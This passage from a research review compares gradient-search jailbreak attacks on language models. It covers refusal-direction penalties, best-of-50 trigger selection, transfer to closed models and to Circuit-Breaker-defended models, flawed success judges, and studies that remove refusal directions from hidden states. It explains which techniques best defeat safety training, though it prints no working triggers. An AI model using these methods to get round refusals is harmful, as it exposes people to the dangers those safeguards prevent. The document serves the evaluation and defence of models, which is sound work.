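Huang and colleagues also tested a penalty that uses a sparse autoencoder instead of the refusal direction, and the results support the general idea. On Llama 3, their attack succeeded on 16% of requests with the autoencoder and 30% with both together. The autoencoder attacks were weaker only on Llama 3, although Huang and colleagues describe them as consistently weaker. When they transferred the triggers to Llama 2, the success rate was 8% with the refusal direction, 20% with the autoencoder and 32% with both.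 The penalty that works best on the model under attack may therefore not produce the triggers that transfer best.

The evidence from ATLA is less precise. Removing either the penalty or the weighting slowed the search on all three models, but Wang and Qi present these ablations only as curves and do not state how much each part contributes.

ATLA also uses different target text. GCG's targets are written by hand and restate the request, while ATLA's are generated automatically and begin a numbered list of steps. The two ablations do not isolate the effect of this change. Wang and Qi's attack on hidden system prompts suggests that the weighting helps somewhat even without a refusal penalty, since the weighted loss recovered 92% of the tokens there and the ordinary loss 85%.

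The most important comparison for DSN is between a penalty weight of zero and a larger one, because at zero only the cosine schedule distinguishes DSN from GCG. Zhou and colleagues found that DSN beat GCG at every weight they tried, including zero, on JailbreakBench, a set of requests built to avoid the repetition in AdvBench. This suggests that their code does weight the token losses, regardless of the printed formula, and that some of DSN's advantage comes from the schedule.

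Zhou and colleagues compare each setting with GCG but do not say that a nonzero weight beats zero. On AdvBench they plot the best result from several runs at each weight, which makes small differences between weights hard to interpret. As support for the cosine schedule, they offer a separate experiment in which the trigger with the lowest full DSN loss in the final batch was also the most successful, which had not been true of GCG. But the full loss also includes the refusal penalty, so this experiment cannot show which component caused the improvement.

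IRIS is therefore the only one of the three studies that provides strong quantitative evidence for the penalty itself. It also penalises hidden states, so its result is weak evidence about whether penalising refusal phrases, or the word "I", would work as well.

### Choosing the best of 50 triggers

Huang and colleagues found that an attacker could gain almost as much by searching many times and keeping the best result. They ran plain GCG, with no refusal penalty, on Llama 2 to get 50 triggers, one for each request. Each trigger was used on its own request, and 34% of the attacks succeeded. When they tried every trigger on all 50 requests, the best one worked on 88%. On Llama 3, the same procedure raised GCG's success rate from 2% to 18%.

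This can happen when a few triggers are far better than the rest. If one trigger in 25 works on 80% of requests and the others work on 5%, the average success rate is 8%, but a batch of 50 has an 87% chance of containing at least one strong trigger. An experimenter who reports the best of 50 will usually publish a figure near 80%, while one who tests the same attack with a randomly chosen trigger will usually publish 5%, and both figures will be accurate.

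The triggers for Llama 2 were at least as uneven. In Huang and colleagues' comparison of source requests, the five best triggers averaged 61% and the five worst averaged zero. The difference between good and bad source requests remained statistically significant over ten random seeds, so chance in the search does not explain all of it. In some cases, the best trigger had failed on the request used to produce it.

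An attacker needs only one good trigger, so choosing the best of 50 is a legitimate strategy. But testing that trigger on the same requests used to choose it can exaggerate its success rate, because the winner tends to be one that suits those requests by luck. When Huang and colleagues tested their best Llama 2 trigger on 50 new requests, its success rate fell only from 88% to 80%, so little of the original rate was due to luck.

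Transfer to a closed model may be less stable. In one table, the best GCG trigger from Llama 3 succeeded on 50% of requests to GPT-3.5-Turbo. In another, which tested requests not used to select the trigger, the success rate was 20%. Luck in the selection is a likely reason for the difference, though the two tests may also have selected their triggers differently.

"Universal" can therefore describe different achievements. DSN searches for a trigger on many requests at once, while IRIS searches on one request at a time and chooses a universal trigger afterwards. Wang and Qi took 100 of ATLA's triggers for Llama-2-7B-Chat, each found using a single request, and tested each on 100 unseen requests. Thirty worked on more than 80% of the requests, compared with nine of GCG's.

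That test also added an instruction telling the model how to begin its reply. Wei and colleagues had found that instructions about wording can suppress refusals without any trigger, so the results measure the trigger and the instruction together. The comparison between ATLA and GCG is still informative if both had the same instruction, but the absolute rates don't show what the triggers can do alone.

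### Transfer to closed models

Huang and colleagues tested their triggers on closed models released between 2023 and early 2025. They got the best results by combining the IRIS loss with AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm unrelated to the method of the same name that Zhou and colleagues used. The algorithm starts from a jailbreak prompt written by a person, so the attack is only partly automatic. Huang's team ran every search on Llama 3 and judged the replies with Llama Guard 2.

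The table compares this algorithm with and without IRIS's changes, under three ways of counting successes. "Own request" uses each trigger only on the request it came from, "best single" uses one selected trigger on 50 new requests, and "any of 50" counts a success if at least one of the 50 triggers works. In each cell, the first figure is for the algorithm alone and the second is for IRIS.

| Model | Own request | Best single | Any of 50 |
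|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2% / 56% | 72% / 90% | 96% / 96% |
| GPT-4 | 0% / 14% | 14% / 52% | not reported |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6% / 46% | 60% / 86% | 68% / 90% |
| GPT-4o | 2% / 54% | 56% / 76% | 70% / 86% |
| o3-mini | not reported | 28% / 66% | 38% / 78% |

The effect of IRIS depends heavily on how success is counted. On GPT-4o, it adds 52 percentage points when each trigger is tried once, on its own request, 20 points for the best single trigger, and 16 points when success by any of the 50 triggers counts. Selecting the best trigger raises the plain algorithm's success rate on GPT-4o from 2% to 56%, slightly more than IRIS does without selection. A penalty and a large number of attempts are partly substitutes, because both help an attacker avoid relying on an average trigger from an unreliable search.

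Other attacks could match IRIS when Huang and colleagues allowed many attempts. When success with any of 50 triggers counted, SCAV reached 92% on GPT-4o and 80% on o3-mini, slightly more than IRIS. With one trigger, IRIS reached 66% on o3-mini and SCAV 40%, but on GPT-4 SCAV's best trigger was slightly ahead, at 54% to 52%. Huang and colleagues also report a significance test comparing the two attacks on GPT-4, with a p-value of 0.013. A difference of one request in 50 could not produce that p-value, so the test must compare something other than these success rates.

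When IRIS was combined with GCG instead of the genetic algorithm, its best trigger succeeded on 22% of requests on GPT-4o and 86% on GPT-3.5-Turbo, compared with 2% and 20% for GCG alone. This is better evidence that the IRIS loss helps an automatic attack, because GCG's search starts without a human-written prompt. Much of the success with the genetic algorithm came from the algorithm itself, which succeeded on 56% of requests on GPT-4o without IRIS and 76% with it.

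The attack also worked on models trained to reason before answering. Huang and colleagues report that the best trigger worked 54% of the time on o1-mini, 48% on o1-preview and 90% on DeepSeek's reasoning model, whose weights are public. For o1-mini, they also recorded the outcome of all 2,500 attempts, which corresponds to 50 triggers on 50 requests. Of these, 538 succeeded, so the average trigger worked 22% of the time. A filter outside the model blocked 1,023 attempts, and the model refused the other 939. At least one of the 50 triggers worked on 88% of requests.

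It is unclear how much access to the closed models an attacker would need to get these results. In the experiments on open models, Huang and colleagues chose the best trigger separately for each target, based on that target's replies. Doing this for a closed model would require 2,500 replies from it before the attack proper began, whereas choosing the trigger by its success on Llama 3 would require none. Their description of the tests on closed models does not make clear which method they used, though they say that the attack sends only one query for each new request.

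The rates were lower on HarmBench's 200 standard requests, which the search had not used. With the HarmBench classifier as the judge, the best trigger succeeded on 56% of requests to GPT-4o, 43% to o1-mini and 26% to GPT-4. The GPT-4o rate was only 44% with Llama Guard 2 as the judge.

ATLA and DSN transferred less widely. Wang and Qi averaged over 100 triggers from Llama 2 and found success rates on GPT-3.5-Turbo of 31.7% for ATLA and 25.3% for GCG. Zhou and colleagues reported 50% for the average DSN trigger from Llama and 95% for the best one. When they restored GPT-3.5-Turbo's one-line default system prompt, the success rate fell to zero. Neither DSN nor GCG triggers transferred to any of the GPT-4, Claude or Gemini models they tried.

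The difference in results on GPT-4 could have several causes, because Huang and colleagues used a different penalty, a different source model and, for their higher rates, a prompt written by a person. Operators can also add filters or retrain a model without announcing it, so the figures from all these tests show how models up to early 2025 behaved when tested and are not estimates for current ones.

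### Circuit Breaker models

Huang and colleagues also attacked two open models protected by Circuit Breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own hidden states when it starts to produce harmful output. On the defended version of Llama 3, their best trigger succeeded on 25% of HarmBench requests, and at least one of the 50 triggers succeeded on 65%. They compare this with 2.5% for GCG, even though GCG had full access to the defended model's weights and IRIS had searched for triggers only on the ordinary Llama 3.

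The comparison shows that the earlier test underestimated the risk, since a defence that blocks 97.5% of attempts using one attack can fail a quarter of the time against another that has less access. It does not isolate the effect of the refusal penalty, because the two attacks used different search methods and IRIS used the best of 50 triggers. Huang and colleagues also copied the earlier test's 2.5% figure from the paper that introduced Circuit Breakers.

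The mixed AdvBench results come closer to a controlled test. With the genetic algorithm, IRIS raised the best trigger's success rate from 34% to 46% on the defended Llama 3 but lowered it from 70% to 56% on the defended Mistral. With GCG, IRIS reached 74% on Llama 3 and 90% on Mistral, the highest rates on these two defended models. Huang and colleagues give no figure for the best plain GCG trigger, so the penalty's contribution to these rates is unknown.

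Another result suggests caution about the absolute numbers. When Huang and colleagues used each plain GCG trigger on its own request, the attack succeeded on 18% of requests to the defended Llama 3, but only 2% of requests to the undefended model, on which they had searched for the triggers. The defence may have made the model more vulnerable to these triggers, but a difference in the prompts or a judge that mislabels disrupted replies seems at least as likely.

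### Why other experiments found little transfer

*Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy; journal version 2025) studied 13 open models using the ordinary target loss, with no refusal penalty. Six of the models, two each from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, had gone through preference optimisation. Transferred triggers had almost no effect on these six, and triggers did not transfer even between Llama 2's 7B and 13B chat models.

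The journal version also reports tests of two other attacks, the genetic algorithm AutoDAN and BEAST, which builds a trigger word by word without using gradients. Both transferred inconsistently from Vicuna, and especially badly to the preference-optimised models, so poor transfer was not unique to GCG.

Huang and colleagues also found little transfer to Llama. Even when they selected the best of 50 GCG triggers for each pair of models, triggers from other models succeeded on at most 4% of requests on Llama 2 and 2% on Llama 3. Rates were much higher on models such as Vicuna and Mistral. Meade and colleagues likewise attribute the difference between their conclusion and Zou and colleagues' mainly to the models tested. When they repeated the 2023 experiment with its original judge and its rule of reporting the best trigger, they got similar rates on Vicuna, Guanaco and MPT, but still no transfer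 to Llama-2-7B-Chat.

Results for direct attacks are harder to reconcile. On Llama 2's 13B chat model, where Meade and colleagues had gained only 4 points, Zhou and colleagues reported a 53% success rate for plain GCG with the HarmBench classifier. On Llama-3-8B, Zhou and colleagues reported 59% for GCG, while Huang and colleagues reported 2%, or 18% after choosing the best of 50. These differences between tests of the same attack are as large as any gain from a refusal penalty.

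The selection rule is one likely cause. Meade and colleagues ran three searches for each source, took the trigger with the lowest loss from each, and averaged the results. Zhou and colleagues' experiments suggest that the lowest-loss trigger is often not the best. Averaging three triggers is also a poor way to detect rare successes. In the example where one trigger in 25 is strong, three random triggers would all be weak 88% of the time. The average measures how well a typical attempt works, and a persistent attacker who keeps the best of 50 might do better.

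The tests differed in other ways too. Meade and colleagues limited most searches to 24 hours, chose varied requests and judged only the first 64 tokens of each reply with the original Llama Guard. Huang and colleagues allowed replies of up to 1,024 tokens, which gives a model more room to produce something the judge would classify as harmful. System prompts can matter as much. In one case Huang and colleagues mention, removing the system prompt raised the genetic algorithm's success rate from 0% to 32%. Only an experiment that varies these conditions one at a time could show how much of the gap each explains.

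Selection also cannot explain everything, since even the best of 50 plain triggers rarely transferred to Llama. To transfer, a trigger has to affect something that the source and target models share. Kolter, Risteski and colleagues found that transfer correlates with the push away from the refusal direction, which suggests that this direction may be part of what the models share. Consistent with this, when Huang and colleagues added successful IRIS triggers to harmful requests, the similarity between the model's hidden states and the refusal direction fell close to the level for harmless requests.

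Those measurements cover only successful triggers, which IRIS had optimised to reduce this kind of signal, so they mainly confirm that the optimisation worked. A better test would compare triggers that reduced the signal equally but differed in whether they transferred.

The searches also ran on a narrow range of models, all of them open, with at most 13 billion parameters and released in 2024 or earlier. Several of the most striking rates come from 50 requests, where sampling error alone can move a result near 50% by about 14 points in either direction. Results also vary between searches. Huang and colleagues report a 34% success rate for plain GCG on Llama 2 in their main comparison, and 54% in an appendix with a different random seed. A gain of 10 or 20 points from a single batch of searches could therefore disappear on a second attempt, though the jump from 2% to 50% on Llama 3 probably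 would not.

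## Whether suppressing a refusal produces a harmful answer

Refusal matching counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of a list of refusal phrases. This is a particularly weak test of an attack that penalises refusing, because the attack optimises nearly the same quantity that the test measures.

### When the loss and the metric overlap

Let $q$ be the probability that a model's reply contains a refusal phrase from the list. The success rate under refusal matching is then $1-q$, and the simplest refusal penalty is $-\log(1-q)$, so minimising the penalty also maximises the success rate. Suppose a trigger reduces $q$ from 0.9 to 0.1 by making the model write nonsense. The penalty falls from 2.30 to 0.11 and the success rate rises from 10% to 90%, even though the model gives no harmful answers.

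DSN comes close to this case. Zhou and colleagues penalise seven phrases during the search and look for 29 when they apply refusal matching. The 29 include six of the seven, as well as "As an", which begins the seventh. Refusal matching would therefore count any reply containing a penalised phrase as a refusal.

The overlap did not exaggerate DSN's advantage. On the five additional models, its average lead over GCG was 13 percentage points by refusal matching and 16 by the HarmBench classifier. The search did not use the classifier, so shared phrases cannot explain the lead measured by the classifier. DSN probably has this lead because it keeps the target loss, which rewards the model for starting to answer the request.

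### Penalising the refusal direction alone

Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, dropped the target loss and used GCG's search to find triggers for Llama-2-7B-Chat solely by reducing the hidden states' projection on the refusal direction. The five versions of their loss differ mainly in whether they use hidden states at one token or all tokens, and in one layer or all layers. Four versions square the projection, as IRIS does. The fifth does not, so its loss keeps falling as the projection drops below zero.

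Each search ran for 200 steps and produced one trigger for use on all requests. Cakar and colleagues tested the triggers on harmful requests not used in the search and judged the replies in three ways. For comparison, they also removed the refusal direction from the model's hidden states without a trigger.

| Method | Refusal matching | LlamaGuard | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
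| Plain GCG | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One token, all layers | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All tokens, one layer | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One token, one layer, no square | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| One token, one layer | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| All tokens, all layers | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Refusal direction removed | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

The widest version scores nearly the same as removing the direction on refusal matching, but it produced harmful answers to 1% of requests according to HarmBench, compared with 62% for removing the direction. The last row shows that both judges can recognise harmful answers from this model to these requests, so their low scores for the triggers are unlikely to be due to a general failure to detect successful attacks.

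The first row shows that refusal matching was a poor metric here. With no trigger, 39% of replies passed refusal matching, but neither judge found any of them harmful. In Qi and colleagues' tests, the same model nearly always opened with a stock refusal, so the high baseline probably reflects a different phrase list, prompt format or set of requests. Plain GCG raised the refusal-matching rate by 37 percentage points without increasing the rate of harmful replies found by either judge.

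Cakar and colleagues do not say what the replies contained. They could have been refusals worded in ways that were not on the list, answers to some other question, or nonsense. The experiment also does not show how well a longer search would do. Zhou and colleagues ran their search for 500 steps, and other researchers have found triggers for Llama-2-7B-Chat that succeed under stricter judges.

The version that measures one token across all layers, which is closest to the penalty in IRIS, did no better than plain GCG on any of the three measures. But Huang and colleagues had far more success on Llama 3 once they added a similar penalty to the target loss. The two experiments used different models and search budgets, and Huang's team searched for a separate trigger for each request. Even so, we would expect this difference if the penalty helps to remove refusals but the target loss is needed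 to get an answer.

The choice of metric also affects what the experiment implies about the model. Cakar and colleagues suggest that refusal may be spread across layers and tokens, because the widest version did best. It scores best under refusal matching and LlamaGuard, but under HarmBench it scores below two of the versions that use one token in one layer. Each version has only one trigger and the scores differ by a few points, so HarmBench's order is not reliable either. Cakar and colleagues also note that a wider loss might simply give the search more information to follow.

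They also report that a different attack, Soft-GCG, was less successful on larger models. On Google's Gemma 3 models, its success rate was 100% with 270 million parameters, 58% with 1 billion, 34% with 4 billion and zero with 12 billion. Soft-GCG uses the ordinary target loss and searches over mixtures of tokens before settling on real ones, so these results are not evidence about suppressing the refusal direction.

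These rates also rest on refusal matching alone. The smallest model became incoherent under the attack, so its 100% is not a rate of harmful answers. A larger model might score lower only because it stays coherent enough to write a recognisable refusal. Cakar and colleagues give no rate for the Gemma models without a trigger, and on Llama 2 the rate without a trigger was already higher than the 34% they report for the 4-billion-parameter model. The zero for the largest model is easier to interpret because it means every reply contained a refusal phrase.

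### What refusal matching gets wrong

Zhou and colleagues labelled 300 replies by hand to see how well different judges agree with people. They counted a reply as harmful only if it would be useful to an attacker, so a link to a nonexistent document did not count. They used 100 of the replies to tune their own judge and compared the judging methods on the other 200.

| Judge | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
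| LlamaGuard | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Refusal matching | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Contradiction judge | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Ensemble | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Accuracy is the share of replies on which the judge agreed with the human label. F1 combines the share of reported successes that are real with the share of real successes that the judge reports. Zhou and colleagues built the contradiction judge, which uses a language-inference model to estimate whether each sentence of the reply contradicts the request or the sentence before it. More contradiction makes a verdict of success less likely. The ensemble takes a majority vote of this judge, HarmBench and GPT-4.

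On 200 replies, the ensemble made about four fewer mistakes than HarmBench, which is too small a difference to show that it is better. Refusal matching made about 12 more mistakes than HarmBench.

Zhou and colleagues describe three kinds of false positive, in which refusal matching reports a success that a person would not:

- The reply begins by agreeing and refuses later, after the part that the metric checks.
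- The reply agrees and then changes the subject.
- The reply repeats the target opening over and over without answering.

False negatives are attacks that refusal matching counts as failures but a person would call successes. Some replies give a harmful answer and then add a disclaimer that the activity is illegal. In others, the harmful answer repeats a word from the request that is also on the refusal list. Checking more of the reply catches late refusals but also more disclaimers, so no cutoff avoids both errors. Zhou and colleagues checked the first 128 tokens for Llama 2 and 512 for other models.

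Refusal matching can therefore underestimate the true success rate. Of the 30 success rates that Zhou and colleagues report for GCG and DSN on the five additional models, refusal matching gave the higher figure in 15 cases and HarmBench in 14, with one tie. The direction depended on the model, with HarmBench always higher on Llama-2-13B and always lower on Llama-3.1-8B. For DSN on AdvBench, the Llama-2-13B success rate was 64% by HarmBench and 38% by refusal matching.

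### Whether the answers are useful

A judge that looks for harmful content may still accept an answer that would be of no help to anyone. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, proposed a score for usefulness. A language model decides whether the reply is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

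$$(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}.$$

"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" compared automated graders with human ratings of 1,361 replies, using the median score from five raters. The replies came from 17 attacks, mostly prompts devised by people rather than triggers found by gradient search. On a scale from 0 to 1, refusal matching overestimated the human rating by 0.484 on average, HarmBench by 0.013 and the StrongREJECT rubric by 0.012.

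Refusal matching also ranked the attacks in the wrong order. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, its rank correlation with the human ratings was −0.394, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse, while HarmBench's was 0.819. A researcher who chose an attack by refusal matching would thus have tended to pick one that human raters considered worse.

Refusal matching did much better on Zhou and colleagues' replies, probably because the attacks were different. Some of Souly and colleagues' attacks translated or encoded the request, which can degrade a model's reply so much that it is neither a refusal nor an answer. Yong and colleagues had reported a 43% success rate on GPT-4 for translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but Souly and colleagues got mostly vacuous or incoherent replies when they tried to reproduce the result.

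Souly and colleagues argue that attacks often damage a model's abilities while getting past its refusals. They applied 37 attacks to Dolphin, a model trained to remove its safety fine-tuning, so that safety training could not explain any fall in quality. They also applied the attacks to 171 harmless multiple-choice questions and had GPT-4o answer them. In both tests, the attacks that most often prevented refusals in ordinary models tended to reduce performance the most.

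Part of the link between more non-refusals and lower ability may come from the measurement. Souly and colleagues used refusal matching to count non-refusals, and an attack that reduces a model to nonsense raises that count while lowering the model's score on any test of ability. The experiments show that non-refusal is often a sign that the attack has impaired the model. They show less clearly whether attacks that people rate as successful do as much damage.

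Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided judging harmful text by using questions with known answers. They made models refuse harmless topics such as mathematics, through instructions or fine-tuning, then attacked them and checked whether the answers were right. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they instead reworded mathematics problems to mention things like bombs, which triggered the refusals it already had. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost among the questions the model does answer:

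$$\text{tax}=\frac{\text{original accuracy}-\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{original accuracy}}.$$

Llama 3.1 70B originally answered 93.9% of school mathematics problems correctly. PAIR, an attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt, reduced that accuracy by up to 91%, which would leave only about 8% of the answers right. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and a related attack called TAP got answers to more than 99% of the questions, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

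Fine-tuning the refusals away, or filling the prompt with many examples of answered questions, left accuracy largely intact. The model therefore still had its original abilities, and the losses under other attacks came from the attacks themselves. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between an attack's success rate and the drop in accuracy it caused, unlike the pattern in Souly and colleagues' tests.

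Nikolić and colleagues also tested GCG, which succeeded about as often as TAP on the school problems. Its tax was very different, and must have been much lower because TAP's was among the highest. The reason may be that GCG's suffix leaves the question unchanged. This suggests that adding a trigger does not inevitably make answers incoherent. However, they did not test DSN, ATLA or IRIS, and a model that can still do arithmetic under attack may not answer harmful requests equally well.

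### How reliable the judges are

Language models judge replies more accurately than refusal matching does, but their accuracy still depends on the model and its instructions. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges on the same human labels. One dataset has 400 replies to five attacks, including GCG and DSN. On this dataset, JADES, which divides a request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each, agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time, compared with 89.5% for StrongREJECT and 88.3% for HarmBench.

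HarmBench's 88.3% is higher than the 80% that Zhou and colleagues found, but Mu counts partly successful replies as successes, while Zhou and colleagues required a useful answer. Mu ranks JADES first on both datasets, but the ranking calls for some caution because one dataset, the 400 labelled replies, comes from the researchers who developed JADES.

That second dataset contains 330 replies from GPT-4o-mini, all of them non-refusals. People labelled 73 of them successful. Refusal matching would accept nearly all 330, even though 78% were failures. The JailbreakBench judge, which asks a language model for a single verdict, was 85.5% accurate, compared with 78% for a judge that rejected every reply. About a third of the replies that the JailbreakBench judge accepted were failures.

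When attacks rarely succeed, even the best judge's errors can distort the measured success rate. JADES counted 5.8% of the failed attempts in the first dataset as successes, so an attack that never worked could appear to succeed about 6% of the time. Most of Cakar and colleagues' scores from LlamaGuard and HarmBench are no higher than that. Both judges gave a score of zero when the prompt had no trigger, so they may make fewer such errors on ordinary refusals, but replies to prompts with a trigger could be harder to classify.

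Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* how much the choice of judge can change the ranking of attacks. They ran eight attacks on three small open models and judged the replies by refusal matching, a trained classifier, and a language model following the StrongREJECT instructions. Translating requests into less common languages ranked first under refusal matching, at 96.0%, and last under the StrongREJECT-style judge, at 2.7%. They read 50 of Vicuna's final replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

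Plain GCG's average success rate across the three models was 66% when measured by refusal matching and 27% when measured by the StrongREJECT-style judge. Nguyen and colleagues had not checked that judge against independent labels, so 27% may not be the true rate. They reviewed one set of replies by hand, in what they describe as an informal check, and estimated 42% success where the judge reported 50%.

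A convincing answer can also be false. StrongREJECT rates how convincing a reply is, which does not establish that its claims are correct. Nikolić and colleagues found detailed mathematical reasoning that led to wrong answers. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary judges with judges that can search the web or check claims against Wikipedia.

Judges also miss successful attacks. OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags harmful text, underestimated the human ratings in Souly and colleagues' test by 0.161. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, the trained classifier gave a success rate of zero for an attack that wraps requests in fiction, while the StrongREJECT-style judge gave 37%. For IRIS's best trigger on GPT-4o, Llama Guard 2 gave a success rate 12 points below the HarmBench classifier's. If both judged the same 200 replies, their verdicts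 differed on at least 24. Llama Guard 2, the judge in most of the IRIS tests, may have missed some real successes.

### Comparing two success rates

Using the same judge for two attacks is not enough to make their success rates comparable. Suppose the true success rate is $p$, the judge recognises a share $r$ of real successes, and it wrongly accepts a share $f$ of failures. The reported rate is then

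$$m = rp + f(1-p).$$

Suppose two attacks each succeed 20% of the time, and a judge recognises 90% of the successes. If it wrongly accepts 6% of the first attack's failures, the reported success rate is 23%. If the second attack produces confused replies and the judge accepts 30% of its failures, the reported rate is 42%. When the attacks are compared, these errors cancel only if the judge makes them equally often on both, which is doubtful when only one attack penalises refusals. To check, researchers need human labels for a sample of replies to each attack.

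Attack results also depend on how many attempts each attack had. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 a hundred times each, with no trigger or rewording, at the default sampling settings of a popular program for running models. Every request got at least one reply that passed refusal matching, and half got at least one that passed the StrongREJECT-style judge. An attack with a hundred attempts should therefore be compared with the unmodified request sent a hundred times. In another test, one attack led another by 64% to 32%, but after Nguyen and colleagues changed the search and limited both attacks to five replies per request, the first attack trailed by 16% to 66%.

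More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attempts as successes, and these errors were independent, an attack that never worked would still appear to succeed on 95% of requests when any of 50 attempts could count. The real effect should be smaller because errors are not independent: a judge is unlikely to mistake a plain refusal for a success, however many it grades. Even so, judge errors affect IRIS's "any of 50" results more than its results for a single trigger.

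Finally, a trigger's success depends on the prompt format. Zhou and colleagues found that a newer version of the software for Llama 2 added a space after the user's message and changed how the prompt began. Nearly 60% of the triggers that had worked with the old format became much less effective with the new one. A trigger may therefore have a low success rate in a later test only because the format has changed, even if the model is the same.

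## What studies of model internals show about refusal

When Huang and colleagues penalised one direction in Llama 3's hidden states, the GCG attack's success rate rose from 2% to 50%. A short trigger cannot teach a model how to carry out a harmful request, so the model must already have been able to answer, and whatever made it refuse must have been fairly easy to disrupt. Several teams have studied the internals of open models to find out what makes them refuse.

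Some experiments in these studies intervene on a model, changing its hidden states or output to see whether its behaviour changes too. Others only find correlations, which may be side effects of refusal.

### Removing and adding the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they compared average hidden states on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. This gave them a candidate direction at each layer for each template token after the request (the fixed markers that end the user's turn and open the model's). They tried the candidates on other requests and kept the one that best turned refusal off when removed and on when added, while changing little else.

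To remove a direction, they subtract each hidden state's component along it:

$$h' = h - \hat r\,(\hat r^{\top} h),$$

where $\hat r$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. They did this at every layer and every token. Without the change, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. With it, refusals fell sharply and the models gave harmful answers. Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, asked for three benefits of yoga, replied that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

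These are interventions in both directions, so they are good evidence that the refusal direction helps to cause refusal. How much of a model's refusal it accounts for depends on the prompt. Arditi and colleagues made the removal permanent by editing the weights, then tested the edited models on 159 HarmBench requests, with and without each model's default system prompt:

| Edited model | Success rate with system prompt | Success rate without it |
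|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's system prompt contains explicit safety instructions, while Qwen's is minimal, but further tests suggested that the wording does not explain the whole difference. With its system prompt, Llama 2 70B gave a harmful answer to fewer than one request in 20 even after the edit, so something other than this direction was still preventing most harmful answers.

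Removing the direction barely affected the models' other abilities. Llama 3 70B solved 90.8% of school mathematics problems, compared with 91.2% before. Scores fell consistently only on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that includes questions about conspiracy theories and misinformation, which are close to what models refuse. Removing a direction cannot add knowledge, so the harmful answers must draw on what the model learned in training. Safety fine-tuning had left that knowledge in place and changed whether the model used it.

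Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof and leave open what the direction represents. They call it the refusal direction because of its effect, but it could equally represent "harm" or "danger".

### Why the opening is the weak point

Work on the refusal direction shows that one change inside a model can turn refusal off. Qi and colleagues studied where in the reply safety training has its effect. They compared chat models with base models and found most of the difference in the first few tokens. This comparison locates the change but does not show that it makes the model safe. Their experiments with forced openings do show this, because they changed the start of the reply directly. Starting with a refusal phrase reduced the base model Gemma-7B's share of harmful replies from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%, much as it had for Llama 2.

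The opening matters so much because a model chooses each token in light of the ones before it. Roughly,

$$P(\text{harmful reply}) = P(\text{compliant opening}) \times P(\text{continues} \mid \text{compliant opening}).$$

Suppose safety training reduces the first probability to 1% and leaves the second at 90%. Without an attack, the model gives a harmful reply 0.9% of the time. A trigger that raises the first probability to 50% increases that rate to 45%, even if it doesn't change the rest of the reply. If training had also reduced the second probability to 5%, the same trigger would succeed only 2.5% of the time.

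Further fine-tuning can quickly undo a change to a reply's opening. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The share of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The model's predictions changed most for the first few tokens, where its loss on the harmful answers had been highest. Its loss on later tokens was already much lower, so the chat model gave the rest of a harmful answer a fairly high probability once the answer had begun. This agrees with the small divergence from the base model at those positions but adds little independent support, because both measurements largely reflect the same fact.

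Safety training methods differ in how far into the reply their effects extend. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that trains in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed harmful tokens 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100 of the reply. The models trained in stages also resisted forced openings better, which the paper attributes to this stronger suppression. That is plausible, but the training changed both at once, so the comparison cannot show that the suppression caused the resistance.

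A model's hidden states can also distinguish harmful text from harmless text long after its output has stopped showing any sign of refusal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the template tokens that normally open the model's turn partway through a reply and reads the hidden states there. These states separate harmful from harmless text more clearly the further into the reply the tokens appear, and much better than hidden states at the reply's ordinary tokens do. "Shallow" therefore describes how training changed the model's output, and the model can still hold information about harm later in the reply.

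### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

If a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it, its representations of harmfulness and refusal must be at least partly separate. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, using Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2 chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared hidden states at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the chat template, immediately before the reply.

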